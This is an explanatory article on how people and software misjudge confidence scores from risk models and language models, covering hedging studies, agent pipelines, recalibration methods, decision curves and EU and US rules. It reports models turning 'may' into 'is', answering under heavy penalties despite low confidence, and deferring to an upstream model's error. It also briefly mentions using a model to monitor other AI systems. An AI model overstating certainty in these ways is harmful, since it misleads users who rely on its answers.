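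In a second experiment, the models' explanations varied in length and described the model as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Readers trusted the models more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their AUC for spotting errors was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence.

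When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at explanations whose wording matched the model's real confidence, readers were better at judging whether the answers were correct. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because few of them knew the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's. A warning that an answer is doubtful is most useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask a specialist.

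These models are old, but later experiments with people fit the pattern. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, a study of 308 people, explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation was visibly inconsistent. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the style of an explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The results are compatible because an explanation can raise trust in every answer without helping people judge which answers to trust.

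### When a hedge helps

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from an AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, the engine began some answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". The table gives the share of questions that participants got right.

| Help | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
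|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74% | 78% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 73% | 90% | 48% |

Overall, hedges offset most of the harm from wrong answers, but people still did much better without the AI on the questions it got wrong. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

Without hedges, the system raised people's accuracy by about 11 points when it was right and lowered it by about 32 when it was wrong, so it would do more good than harm only if it was right at least 75% of the time. With hedges, it would need to be right only about 58% of the time. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate system the same way.

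Kim and colleagues attached the hedges to answers at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right. The hedges helped by making people more careful with a system that was often wrong. With a system that was right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly make people doubt correct answers.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied hedges that carry information. In their task, a person describes a puzzle piece, and a model has to find and place it without the person seeing the result. The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people. With the model's usual messages, people accepted 78% of wrong placements and couldn't distinguish them from right ones. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and hedged on wrong moves, people accepted only 36% of wrong placements but still 74% of right ones.

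But the researchers had placed those hedges themselves, knowing which moves were wrong. The model's own uncertainty identified errors only slightly better than chance, so hedges based on it could do more harm than good. The models also seldom expressed doubt unprompted. The share of turns with a request for clarification ranged from 3.5% (GPT-4.1) to 16.7% (GPT-5).

More detailed warnings can also backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking individual words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding its errors. Marking the relations between parts of an answer led them to run fewer searches of their own. They may have taken the marks as a sign that someone had already checked the answer.

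### Hedges lost in rewriting

The summary in the X-ray example is based on a real case. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models sentences from radiology reports and scientific papers to rewrite. One radiologist had suggested COPD as one of several possible explanations for the enlarged space, but the small open model Qwen3 8B rewrote the sentence to say that COPD was the explanation. The table shows how often each model made a sentence noticeably more or less certain.

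| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as to make it less certain when paraphrasing it. Claude had made 20% of radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The figure would have reached 67% if each paraphrase had independently strengthened a fifth of the sentences, but many sentences probably had no hedge to remove.

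Another language model judged the changes in certainty. It agreed with the average human judgement better than a typical individual did, but people often disagreed about which of two sentences was more certain. Belem and colleagues chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained a hedge, so the rates in ordinary reports may be lower. Earlier research found that human writers also made about 30% of scientific findings sound more certain when reporting them in the media. A hospital that replaced its human summaries with a model's might therefore not lose hedges at a higher rate, but it could lose them in far more documents.

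### From one model to the next

AI agents often split a task across several models or several steps. Suppose four steps each succeed 90% of the time and an error in any of them ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the result is right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The confidence reported at the last step may still be 90%, because it covers only that step.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that doubt disappears because models pass on their choices without showing how uncertain they were. A model sends the same database search request whether it is certain of that search or only slightly prefers it to another, so the next model can't tell when the choice was nearly a tie. In the paper's experiments, every model tested was less overconfident when it also received a signal of the earlier model's uncertainty.

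They also argue that a single confidence score isn't enough to tell the next model what to do. A confidence of 60% might mean that the user's question was ambiguous, in which case the next model should ask what the user meant, or that a search found little evidence, in which case it should search again.

Models can also give too much weight to an earlier model's message. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), researchers gave a second model enough evidence to answer by itself, then added a message from a first model. The message led the second model to abandon up to 32% of the answers it would otherwise have got right. In 94% of audited cases, it switched to the same mistake as the first model. A correct message can also fix a wrong answer, so these figures don't measure the net effect of the models working together.

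### When software reads the number

A program sends a typed decision model a description of a situation, a question and a list of possible answers. The model returns a probability for each answer instead of a sentence, so there are no hedging words to drop. The program then compares the probabilities with a cut-off. For example, an insurer's software might pay a claim automatically if "valid" gets at least 90% and send all other claims to a clerk.

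TypeSafe AI released Jev, the typed decision model that Ibrahim and Zaki tested, on 15 September 2026. It usually answers in under half a second and costs about four cents per million input tokens. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 papers that appeared within nine days of the release. This evidence is early, and it may not apply to later versions because most of the papers tested essentially one version of Jev.

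In one of the papers, Jev read police descriptions of road crashes and estimated the probability that various details were present. Its probabilities implied that 4.8% of the details were present, but people who read the same descriptions found only 2.7%. An agency that added up the probabilities would report 48 cases for every 27 real ones. Jev also gives probabilities only in whole percentages and apparently never below 1%, so its estimate for a detail present in one crash in 1,000 is at least ten times too high. Recalibrating the probabilities on human-labelled cases cut the calibration error by more than two-thirds.

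Another paper used Jev to detect misbehaviour by other AI systems. The expected calibration error was 4.7 points when all the test sets were pooled, but the median for a single set was 16.8 points. According to Tang and Zheng, Jev's average probability was above the base rate on some sets and below it on others. The errors therefore largely cancelled out in the pooled figure, as they did for the invented model that answered easy and hard questions. Anyone using Jev on only one kind of case would face the larger error.

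A high probability doesn't always mean the choice is right. On a test of whether models use the right software tools, Jev's wrong choices had an average confidence of 77.8%. A program that acted on anything above 70% would probably have carried out many of them. The names of the options can also affect performance. When researchers swapped the names "yes" and "no" but left each option's definition in place, Jev's AUC fell from 0.815 to 0.581.

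Many systems send low-confidence cases to a more capable model. In one study of AI judges, such a combination scored 92.5 at 57% of the cost of using the expensive model alone, which scored 93.1. But this approach doesn't catch confident errors, because those cases are never sent on. Getting a second opinion on every case might not catch them either. In a study of grading against set criteria, three inexpensive language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on its most confident errors. Some of those "errors" may be mistakes in the human grades, but different models can also make the same mistakes.

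Even an accurate probability doesn't tell a program what to do. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, makes this explicit for robots that have to decide whether to carry out an instruction or ask about it first. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, asking about one costs 2, and asking about a clear and safe one costs 1. If *p* is the probability that the instruction is clear and the only other possibility is that it is unsafe, acting is cheaper when

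20 × (1 − *p*) < *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 18/19, or about 95%. If the only other possibility is that the instruction is ambiguous, acting on it wrongly costs 5 and asking is the right response, so the cut-off is 5/6, or 83%. A robot that is 90% sure an instruction is clear should therefore ask in the first situation and act in the second. In the X-ray example, likewise, a 55% chance of COPD may be enough to justify a breathing test but not years of medication.

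### Do models act on their own confidence?

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models decline to answer when they are unsure and mistakes are heavily penalized. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points, with the penalty stated in the request. By the same calculation that applies to the penalties Kalai and colleagues propose, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure when the penalty is 10 points, and 99% sure when it is 100.

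The models almost never declined to answer, however large the penalty. The table gives results for four of them on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. On this scale, declining every question scores 0 and getting every question wrong scores close to −1. The last column shows the results when the researchers applied the rule for the model, using its stated confidence.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model's own choices | Score, rule applied |
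|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |

GPT-5 nano's confidence in its answers averaged only 51%, but it kept answering when answering required at least 91% confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Applying the rule to their stated confidence recovered most of the lost points, so that confidence contained useful information. But it was still too high, because none of these models scored better than it would have by declining every question.

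Later results are less bleak. According to Derner, one study found that models adjusted in the right direction when told the penalty for mistakes, but not nearly enough, and another found that mainly reasoning models responded to stated penalties. Some newer models also often decline to answer, as Gemini 4 Carbon does on AA-Omniscience, but that doesn't show that they would decline more often if the penalty for mistakes were higher.

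*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives its finding in its title. If that finding is right, a stated confidence of 90% is better evidence that a model will stand by its answer than that the answer is true.

### Old errors in a new chain

Most of the errors in the older cases have a close counterpart here.

| Error | Older case | With language models |
|---|---|---|
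| Taking a score for a probability | A face-match score of 37.3% in South Wales | Token probabilities averaging 97% in the puzzle task, where 53% of moves were right |
| Miscalibration | Heart-risk equations that were 86% too high for men | Jev's 4.8% for details present in 2.7% of cases |
| Ignoring the base rate | One face-search cut-off for galleries of very different sizes | Jev's probabilities on test sets with different base rates |
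| Badly placed cut-off | Sepsis alerts that missed two-thirds of cases | Models that answer however large the penalty |
| Dropped hedge | Detroit police treating a "possible match" as an identification | "May be due to COPD" becoming "is due to COPD" |
| Doubt lost on the way | Investors who saw a credit score but not what a loan officer might have found | A search request that hides a near-tie |
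| Second check that repeats the first | Officers comparing faces that software had picked for their resemblance | Language models repeating Jev's confident errors |

Typed decision models fit the comparison best, because they produce a number for a defined question and a program applies a cut-off to it. OxRec's developers could test it on past Dutch cases because it had one task and a known population. Chatbots fit less well, because a chatbot may answer questions about a drug dose, a lease and a football match within an hour, and there is no single group of cases to check its "90% sure" against. A hospital that uses the chatbot for only one task can define the population and check the chatbot's confidence on it.

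Judges who saw a COMPAS score could mistake an 8 for an 80% risk, but a chatbot's reader often has no number to misread and goes by the length and fluency of the text instead. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review for surgeons, warns that a well-written answer can make a difficult case seem settled. Unlike those judges, however, chatbot users can ask the model how sure it is and what its sources are.

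### Harm that would leave no record

None of these studies documents a patient, borrower, job applicant or suspect who was harmed because someone misjudged a language model's confidence. The nearest case, mentioned by Kim and colleagues, is that of a lawyer who gave a court a brief containing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT's confident style probably helped to deceive the lawyer, but the lawyer also failed to look up the cases.

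Researchers in medicine have shown that a language model's confidence can be uninformative, but they have not measured what happened to patients as a result. *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine*, a review, reports that models worded wrong recommendations as assertively as right ones. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model predicted which haemorrhage patients would later lose blood supply to part of the brain. Its average confidence was about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong. About a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong.

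The model wrongly classed patients as low-risk less often than the two specialists in the same study did, mainly because it classed fewer patients as low-risk overall. This also led to more false alarms.

Harm caused by a misjudged confidence would be hard to prove. In the X-ray example, an investigator would need the model's original 55%, the first answer with its "may", and some reason to think that the doctor would have ordered another test if the "may" had been kept. But the record would contain only a diagnosis, perhaps with a doctor's signature. A lender's file might contain only "declined". Kathryn, the pain patient in Michigan, could connect her loss of care to NarxCare because her gynaecologist's letter cited its report, but a doctor who had relied on a chatbot's summary might not mention it.

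## Which safeguards reduce the harm?

Files often don't show that someone misread a score, so it is better to correct the score, or how people use it, before anyone acts on it. Recalibration is the earliest opportunity to do this, and there are three common methods.

The simplest adds the same constant, *a*, to the logarithm of everyone's odds:

new log odds = old log odds + *a*.

Statisticians call this shifting the intercept. It multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, which is what Bayes' rule requires when only the base rate has changed. Suppose the model from the first invented hospital, where 20% of patients develop the infection, is used at the hospital where 5% do. The prior odds fall from 1:4 to 1:19, so the correction multiplies each patient's odds by 4/19, or about 0.21.

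| Original probability | After the shift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 65% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 4% | 0.9% |

The new hospital can adjust *a* until the predicted number of infections equals the number it has observed, so it doesn't need to know the old base rate.

Shifting the intercept doesn't work when the relation between a patient's characteristics and the outcome has changed. Suppose a model gives patients under 70 a 20% risk and older patients 40%, but at a new hospital both groups have a risk of 20%. If half the patients are under 70, the model predicts 30% on average. Shifting the intercept until the average is 20% gives the younger patients about 12% and the older ones about 28%, which is wrong for both groups. The hospital would have to estimate the effect of age again from its own records. OxRec had this problem after its developers corrected its average for the Netherlands but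 kept the Swedish weights.

A second method also multiplies the log odds by a constant, *b*:

new log odds = *a* + *b* × old log odds.

If *b* is below 1, the probabilities become less extreme. Kadavath and colleagues did this by dividing a language model's log odds by 2.5. Platt scaling sets both constants by fitting a logistic regression to past outcomes.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. Suppose four equally large groups of patients, in order of rising score, fall ill at rates of 5%, 12%, 9% and 30%. The middle two rates are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both a risk of 10.5%. It can correct errors of almost any shape, but it needs more data than the other two methods. If the top group contained only four patients and all of them fell ill, the method would give every later patient with such a score an estimated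 risk of 100%.

None of these methods can make a model better at telling apart two people with the same score.

### Correcting the words as well as the number

A chatbot's user may never see a recalibrated number, so the system in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) corrects the wording too. It first estimates how confident an answer will sound to different readers, then uses Platt scaling to adjust the average of those estimates to match how often such answers are right. Next it looks up hedging phrases that convey roughly the corrected confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. If answers that sound 90% certain are right only 60% of the time, "It is certainly" might become "It is probably".

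The researchers tested the system with five open models on three sets of questions. It improved calibration by up to 58%. It also improved, by up to 66%, a measure of how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right. Both figures are best results, and they come from the kinds of question the correction was fitted to. Language models rather than people judged how confident each phrase in the system's list sounded. A second model that summarises the answer can still change "probably" to "is".

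### Is the model better than flagging everyone?

Even with good probabilities, somebody has to choose a cut-off. The rule that compares the costs of a miss and a false alarm gives the answer if people agree on those costs. When they don't, a *decision curve*, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, shows how much the disagreement matters. It plots a model's *net benefit* at each cut-off *t*:

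net benefit = (correct flags / patients) − (false alarms / patients) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

The last factor converts false alarms into the same units as correct flags. At a cut-off of 10% it is 1/9, because anyone who chooses that cut-off accepts nine false alarms for each case found. In the first invented hospital, a 10% cut-off gives 172 correct flags and 128 false alarms per 1,000 patients, so the net benefit is 172 − 128/9, or about 158. Flagging everyone would give 200 − 800/9, or about 111.

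The table repeats the calculation for other cut-offs, and for a version of the model that halves every probability. Flagging nobody always scores zero.

| Cut-off | Flag everyone | Calibrated model | Halved probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 175 | 175 | 168 |
| 15% | 59 | 149 | 146 |
| 30% | −143 | 126 | 86 |
| 60% | −1,000 | 75 | 0 |

At a cut-off of 3%, the hospital would do better to flag everyone than to use the halved probabilities, even though the halved and calibrated versions of the model have the same AUC. The calibrated model is never worse than flagging everyone or flagging no one, so a doctor who prefers a 15% cut-off and a manager who prefers 30% can both support using it even if they disagree about the cut-off.

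The company that sells the model shouldn't be left to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each case caught, because it suffers from neither the false alarms nor the missed cases. Patients know more than the company about what a needless operation is like, and nurses know how many alerts they can answer. In courts and policing, the people harmed have no say, which is a reason for elected officials to set that ratio and publish it. When British police chiefs lowered the cut-off for face searches, they had no count of the innocent people affected. To use a decision curve, they would have had to put a value on each false match, though the curve wouldn't have given them the count.

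### What should the screen show?

The hospital where 1% of patients develop the infection could replace a bare alert with the sentence "About 1 in 13 patients flagged here develops this infection." That is the positive predictive value at the local base rate. With this sentence, the nurse doesn't have to do a calculation that most people get wrong, and expressing the number as a count helps some readers.

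There is little evidence that this would change decisions. Douglas County's caseworkers didn't discuss the percentage beside their score, though the county could try showing it alone. A single figure for all flagged patients also hides differences among them. In the first hospital it would be 67%, although some flagged patients have a 90% risk and others 50%. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, the patient's own probability is more useful.

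Designers sometimes leave out a range because they fear readers will stop trusting the number. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found only a small loss of trust when they told people that a figure was uncertain, and most of that loss came from stating the uncertainty in words instead of numbers. But a range can also falsely reassure readers, because it usually covers only the error from limited training data. A range around OxRec's probabilities would not have revealed that the software had swapped two formulas.

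Another option is to withhold the number until the reader has made a first judgement. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI, but participants liked them least. Douglas County's teams, who were also supposed to decide first, rarely changed their minds, so withholding a score may also lead people to disregard a good one.

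### Passing doubtful cases to someone else

A system can also refer uncertain cases to a second reader. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the system refers the 200 cases with the least confident predictions, which include 60 of the errors. If the second reader judges those 200 independently and is wrong 10% of the time, 20 errors remain among them. With the 40 errors in the other 800 cases, the total is 60. If the second reader instead repeats 80% of the model's mistakes and makes no others, 48 errors remain among the referred cases and the total is 88.

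Referral therefore works best when the second reader has information the model lacks, as Allegheny's call workers did. An officer who checks a face match has much less to add, and so does a second language model that tends to make the same mistakes as the first model. In those cases a second opinion can do harm, because the file will show that two readers agreed.

An agency can estimate how many confident errors it is missing by having someone check a random sample of the cases the model didn't refer.

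Referral can also burden some groups more than others. A lender that refers applicants with uncertain scores will refer more people with thin credit files. These applicants benefit if a loan officer then looks at their rent payments and bank statements, but if referral means a three-week delay or an unstated refusal, they are worse off than if the lender had relied on the noisy score.

### How many cases does it take to notice?

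Whoever uses a model has to keep checking it, and for rare events this takes many cases. If a hospital's model predicts 33 cases of sepsis and 25 occur, chance could easily explain the gap. If it predicts 133 and 100 occur, the gap is proportionally the same, but chance almost certainly can't explain it. As a rough guide, the 95% margin of error on the ratio of actual to predicted events is two divided by the square root of the number of events.

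| Events observed | Margin of error | Patients needed if 2% have the event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±40% | 1,250 |
| 100 | ±20% | 5,000 |
| 400 | ±10% | 20,000 |

Comparing the average predicted risk with the actual event rate checks a model only on average. In their 2019 article on calibration, Van Calster and colleagues suggested that a hospital needs at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without to check whether a model is right at each level of risk. Checking men and women separately roughly doubles that number. A small hospital may have to pool its records with others, or adjust only the model's intercept until it has more data, because that adjustment requires estimating just one number.

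### When treatment makes the prediction look wrong

Monitoring can also make a good model worse. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of sepsis without early treatment. Staff treat all of them early, which prevents half the cases. The hospital's analyst sees 100 cases instead of the predicted 200 and halves the model's probabilities. The next 1,000 such patients are given a 10% risk, which is below the hospital's 15% cut-off for early treatment, so staff don't treat them early and about 200 develop sepsis.

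*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same mistake can be built into a model from the start, because its training data include patients whom doctors had already treated. One model was meant to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively, and sending them home would have deprived them of that treatment. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a milder version of the problem because its developers ignored statins that people started taking during the study.

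Adding the treatment to the model as another input doesn't solve this. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs. A New Zealand model called PREDICT puts her five-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 15%. If her doctor changes the entry for the drugs to "no", the estimate falls to 11%. She would still be unwise to stop taking them, since people on these drugs are at higher risk largely because of the conditions that led doctors to prescribe them.

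The problem is common in models meant to guide treatment choices. One review covered 58 studies that predicted how patients would fare on a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who were put on the machine, though the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whom to put on it.

The researchers recommend estimating two risks for each patient, one with the treatment and one without. This requires assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others, and the data may not include those reasons. A randomised trial gives stronger evidence, but it is acceptable only if nobody yet knows whether acting on the score helps. At a minimum, a hospital should record who received treatment after an alert, so that its analysts don't mistake a prevented case for a false alarm.

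Courts face the same difficulty. When a judge detains a defendant because of a high score, no one can find out whether he would have committed a crime if released.

### When the score is itself the decision

People who are wrongly scored can rarely check any of this themselves, and the company that produced the score can say that someone else made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment.

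SCHUFA is a German company that gives lenders estimates of how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the lending decisions.

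The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that producing a probability that someone will repay a loan is already such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

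Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Safeguards must accompany it, including the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. Where a national law authorises the scoring, the safeguards must also include "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" and steps to minimise errors. A badly miscalibrated score arguably doesn't meet these requirements, but the judgment doesn't mention calibration.

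The judgment's reach depends on how strongly the recipient relies on the score. The court took the German court's description of the banks' behaviour as its starting point (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An employer that automatically rejects everyone below a certain match score looks much like those banks, unlike one whose recruiters often overrule the score. The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

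### Duties that start in December 2027

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring makers of systems it classes as high-risk to manage risks, control the quality of their data, and make the systems accurate, robust and open to human oversight. High-risk systems include many that score borrowers, job applicants and people suspected of crimes. Lawmakers postponed these requirements in 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act, such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

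One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Raposo (2026), who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

The act requires makers to state a system's accuracy and the measure they used, but that measure doesn't have to be calibration, so a company could report only an AUC. The act also requires data that suit the place where the system will be used, which is closer to a rule about base rates. The missing standards could still require calibration explicitly.

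It isn't clear which scores the AI Act covers. The Dutch inspectors decided that OxRec is an AI system and STATIC-99R is not. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) find the first conclusion plausible, because an algorithm learned OxRec's weights from prisoners' records. But they hesitate, since people chose which characteristics to include and how to combine them, as they do in ordinary statistics. Yet a method of similar complexity, often used in spam filters, usually counts as machine learning. What the method is called makes no difference to a defendant, because a points scale with unchecked percentages can mislead a court just as badly as an AI system can.

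### Looser American rules for clinical scores

In the United States, the federal government has been reducing what makers of clinical software must disclose. Since January 2025, certified health record software has had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool it offers, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including the tool's intended population, training data, validation and performance. Calibration was not a separate item, but a hospital could at least see whether the tool had been tested on patients like its own.

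In October 2026, the health department finalised a rule that ends this requirement (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). In ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the department argues that developers will have more time for what hospitals need, and that more competition will give hospitals more choice. The rule takes effect in late December, except for some provisions, which start on 1 January 2027. Hospitals can still ask for the information, but small hospitals may have little power to insist on it.

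The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has also relaxed its approach. In 2022 it said that software giving a risk score for a specific disease did not qualify for the exemption from device rules that covers some decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued in January 2026, replaces that policy. According to *FDA loosens the reins*, by the law firm McDermott, the agency deleted the statement and gave a risk score as an example of software it may choose not to regulate. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* says that a tool that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established data can be exempt from device rules, but one that predicts imminent events cannot. On that reading, a score like PREVENT could be exempt, while a sepsis alert probably could not.

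To qualify for the exemption, software must let doctors review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Frier Levitt, another law firm, reports that the agency recommends describing the intended patients, the inputs, and how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A doctor could learn from that description that a model was developed on a population with a different base rate. But the guidance isn't binding, and the description need not include the model's positive predictive value at the doctor's own hospital.

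### What American lenders must tell applicants

American credit law mostly gives people a right to information. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit score must disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered it. An applicant may learn that she scored 640 on a scale from 300 to 850, but not what share of people with that score default.

One provision of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, comes close to requiring recalibration. A lender may use an applicant's age in a scoring system only if the system is statistically sound. The lender must base the system on reasonably recent applicants, validate it, retest it periodically and adjust it when it stops predicting well. These requirements would have caught some of the drift in mortgage scores before 2008, though a lender might argue that a system still predicts well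 as long as it ranks borrowers correctly.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main demands on a score | Calibration or base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | In force | Sound statistics, human intervention, right to contest | Not named |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 and August 2028 | Accuracy, suitable data, human oversight | Not named |
| US health record certification | Disclosure duty ending | Validation and performance details | Not named |
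| FDA guidance | In force, not binding | Doctor can review the basis | Population and validation described |
| US Regulation B, systems that use age | In force | Recent data, repeated validation | Partly, through revalidation |

A model with badly wrong probabilities could satisfy most of these rules if it ranked people well and a human approved each decision. Buyers can demand more than the law requires. A hospital or county could refuse to pay for a model until the supplier has compared the model's probabilities with outcomes in the buyer's own records, and could require the supplier to repeat the comparison every year.
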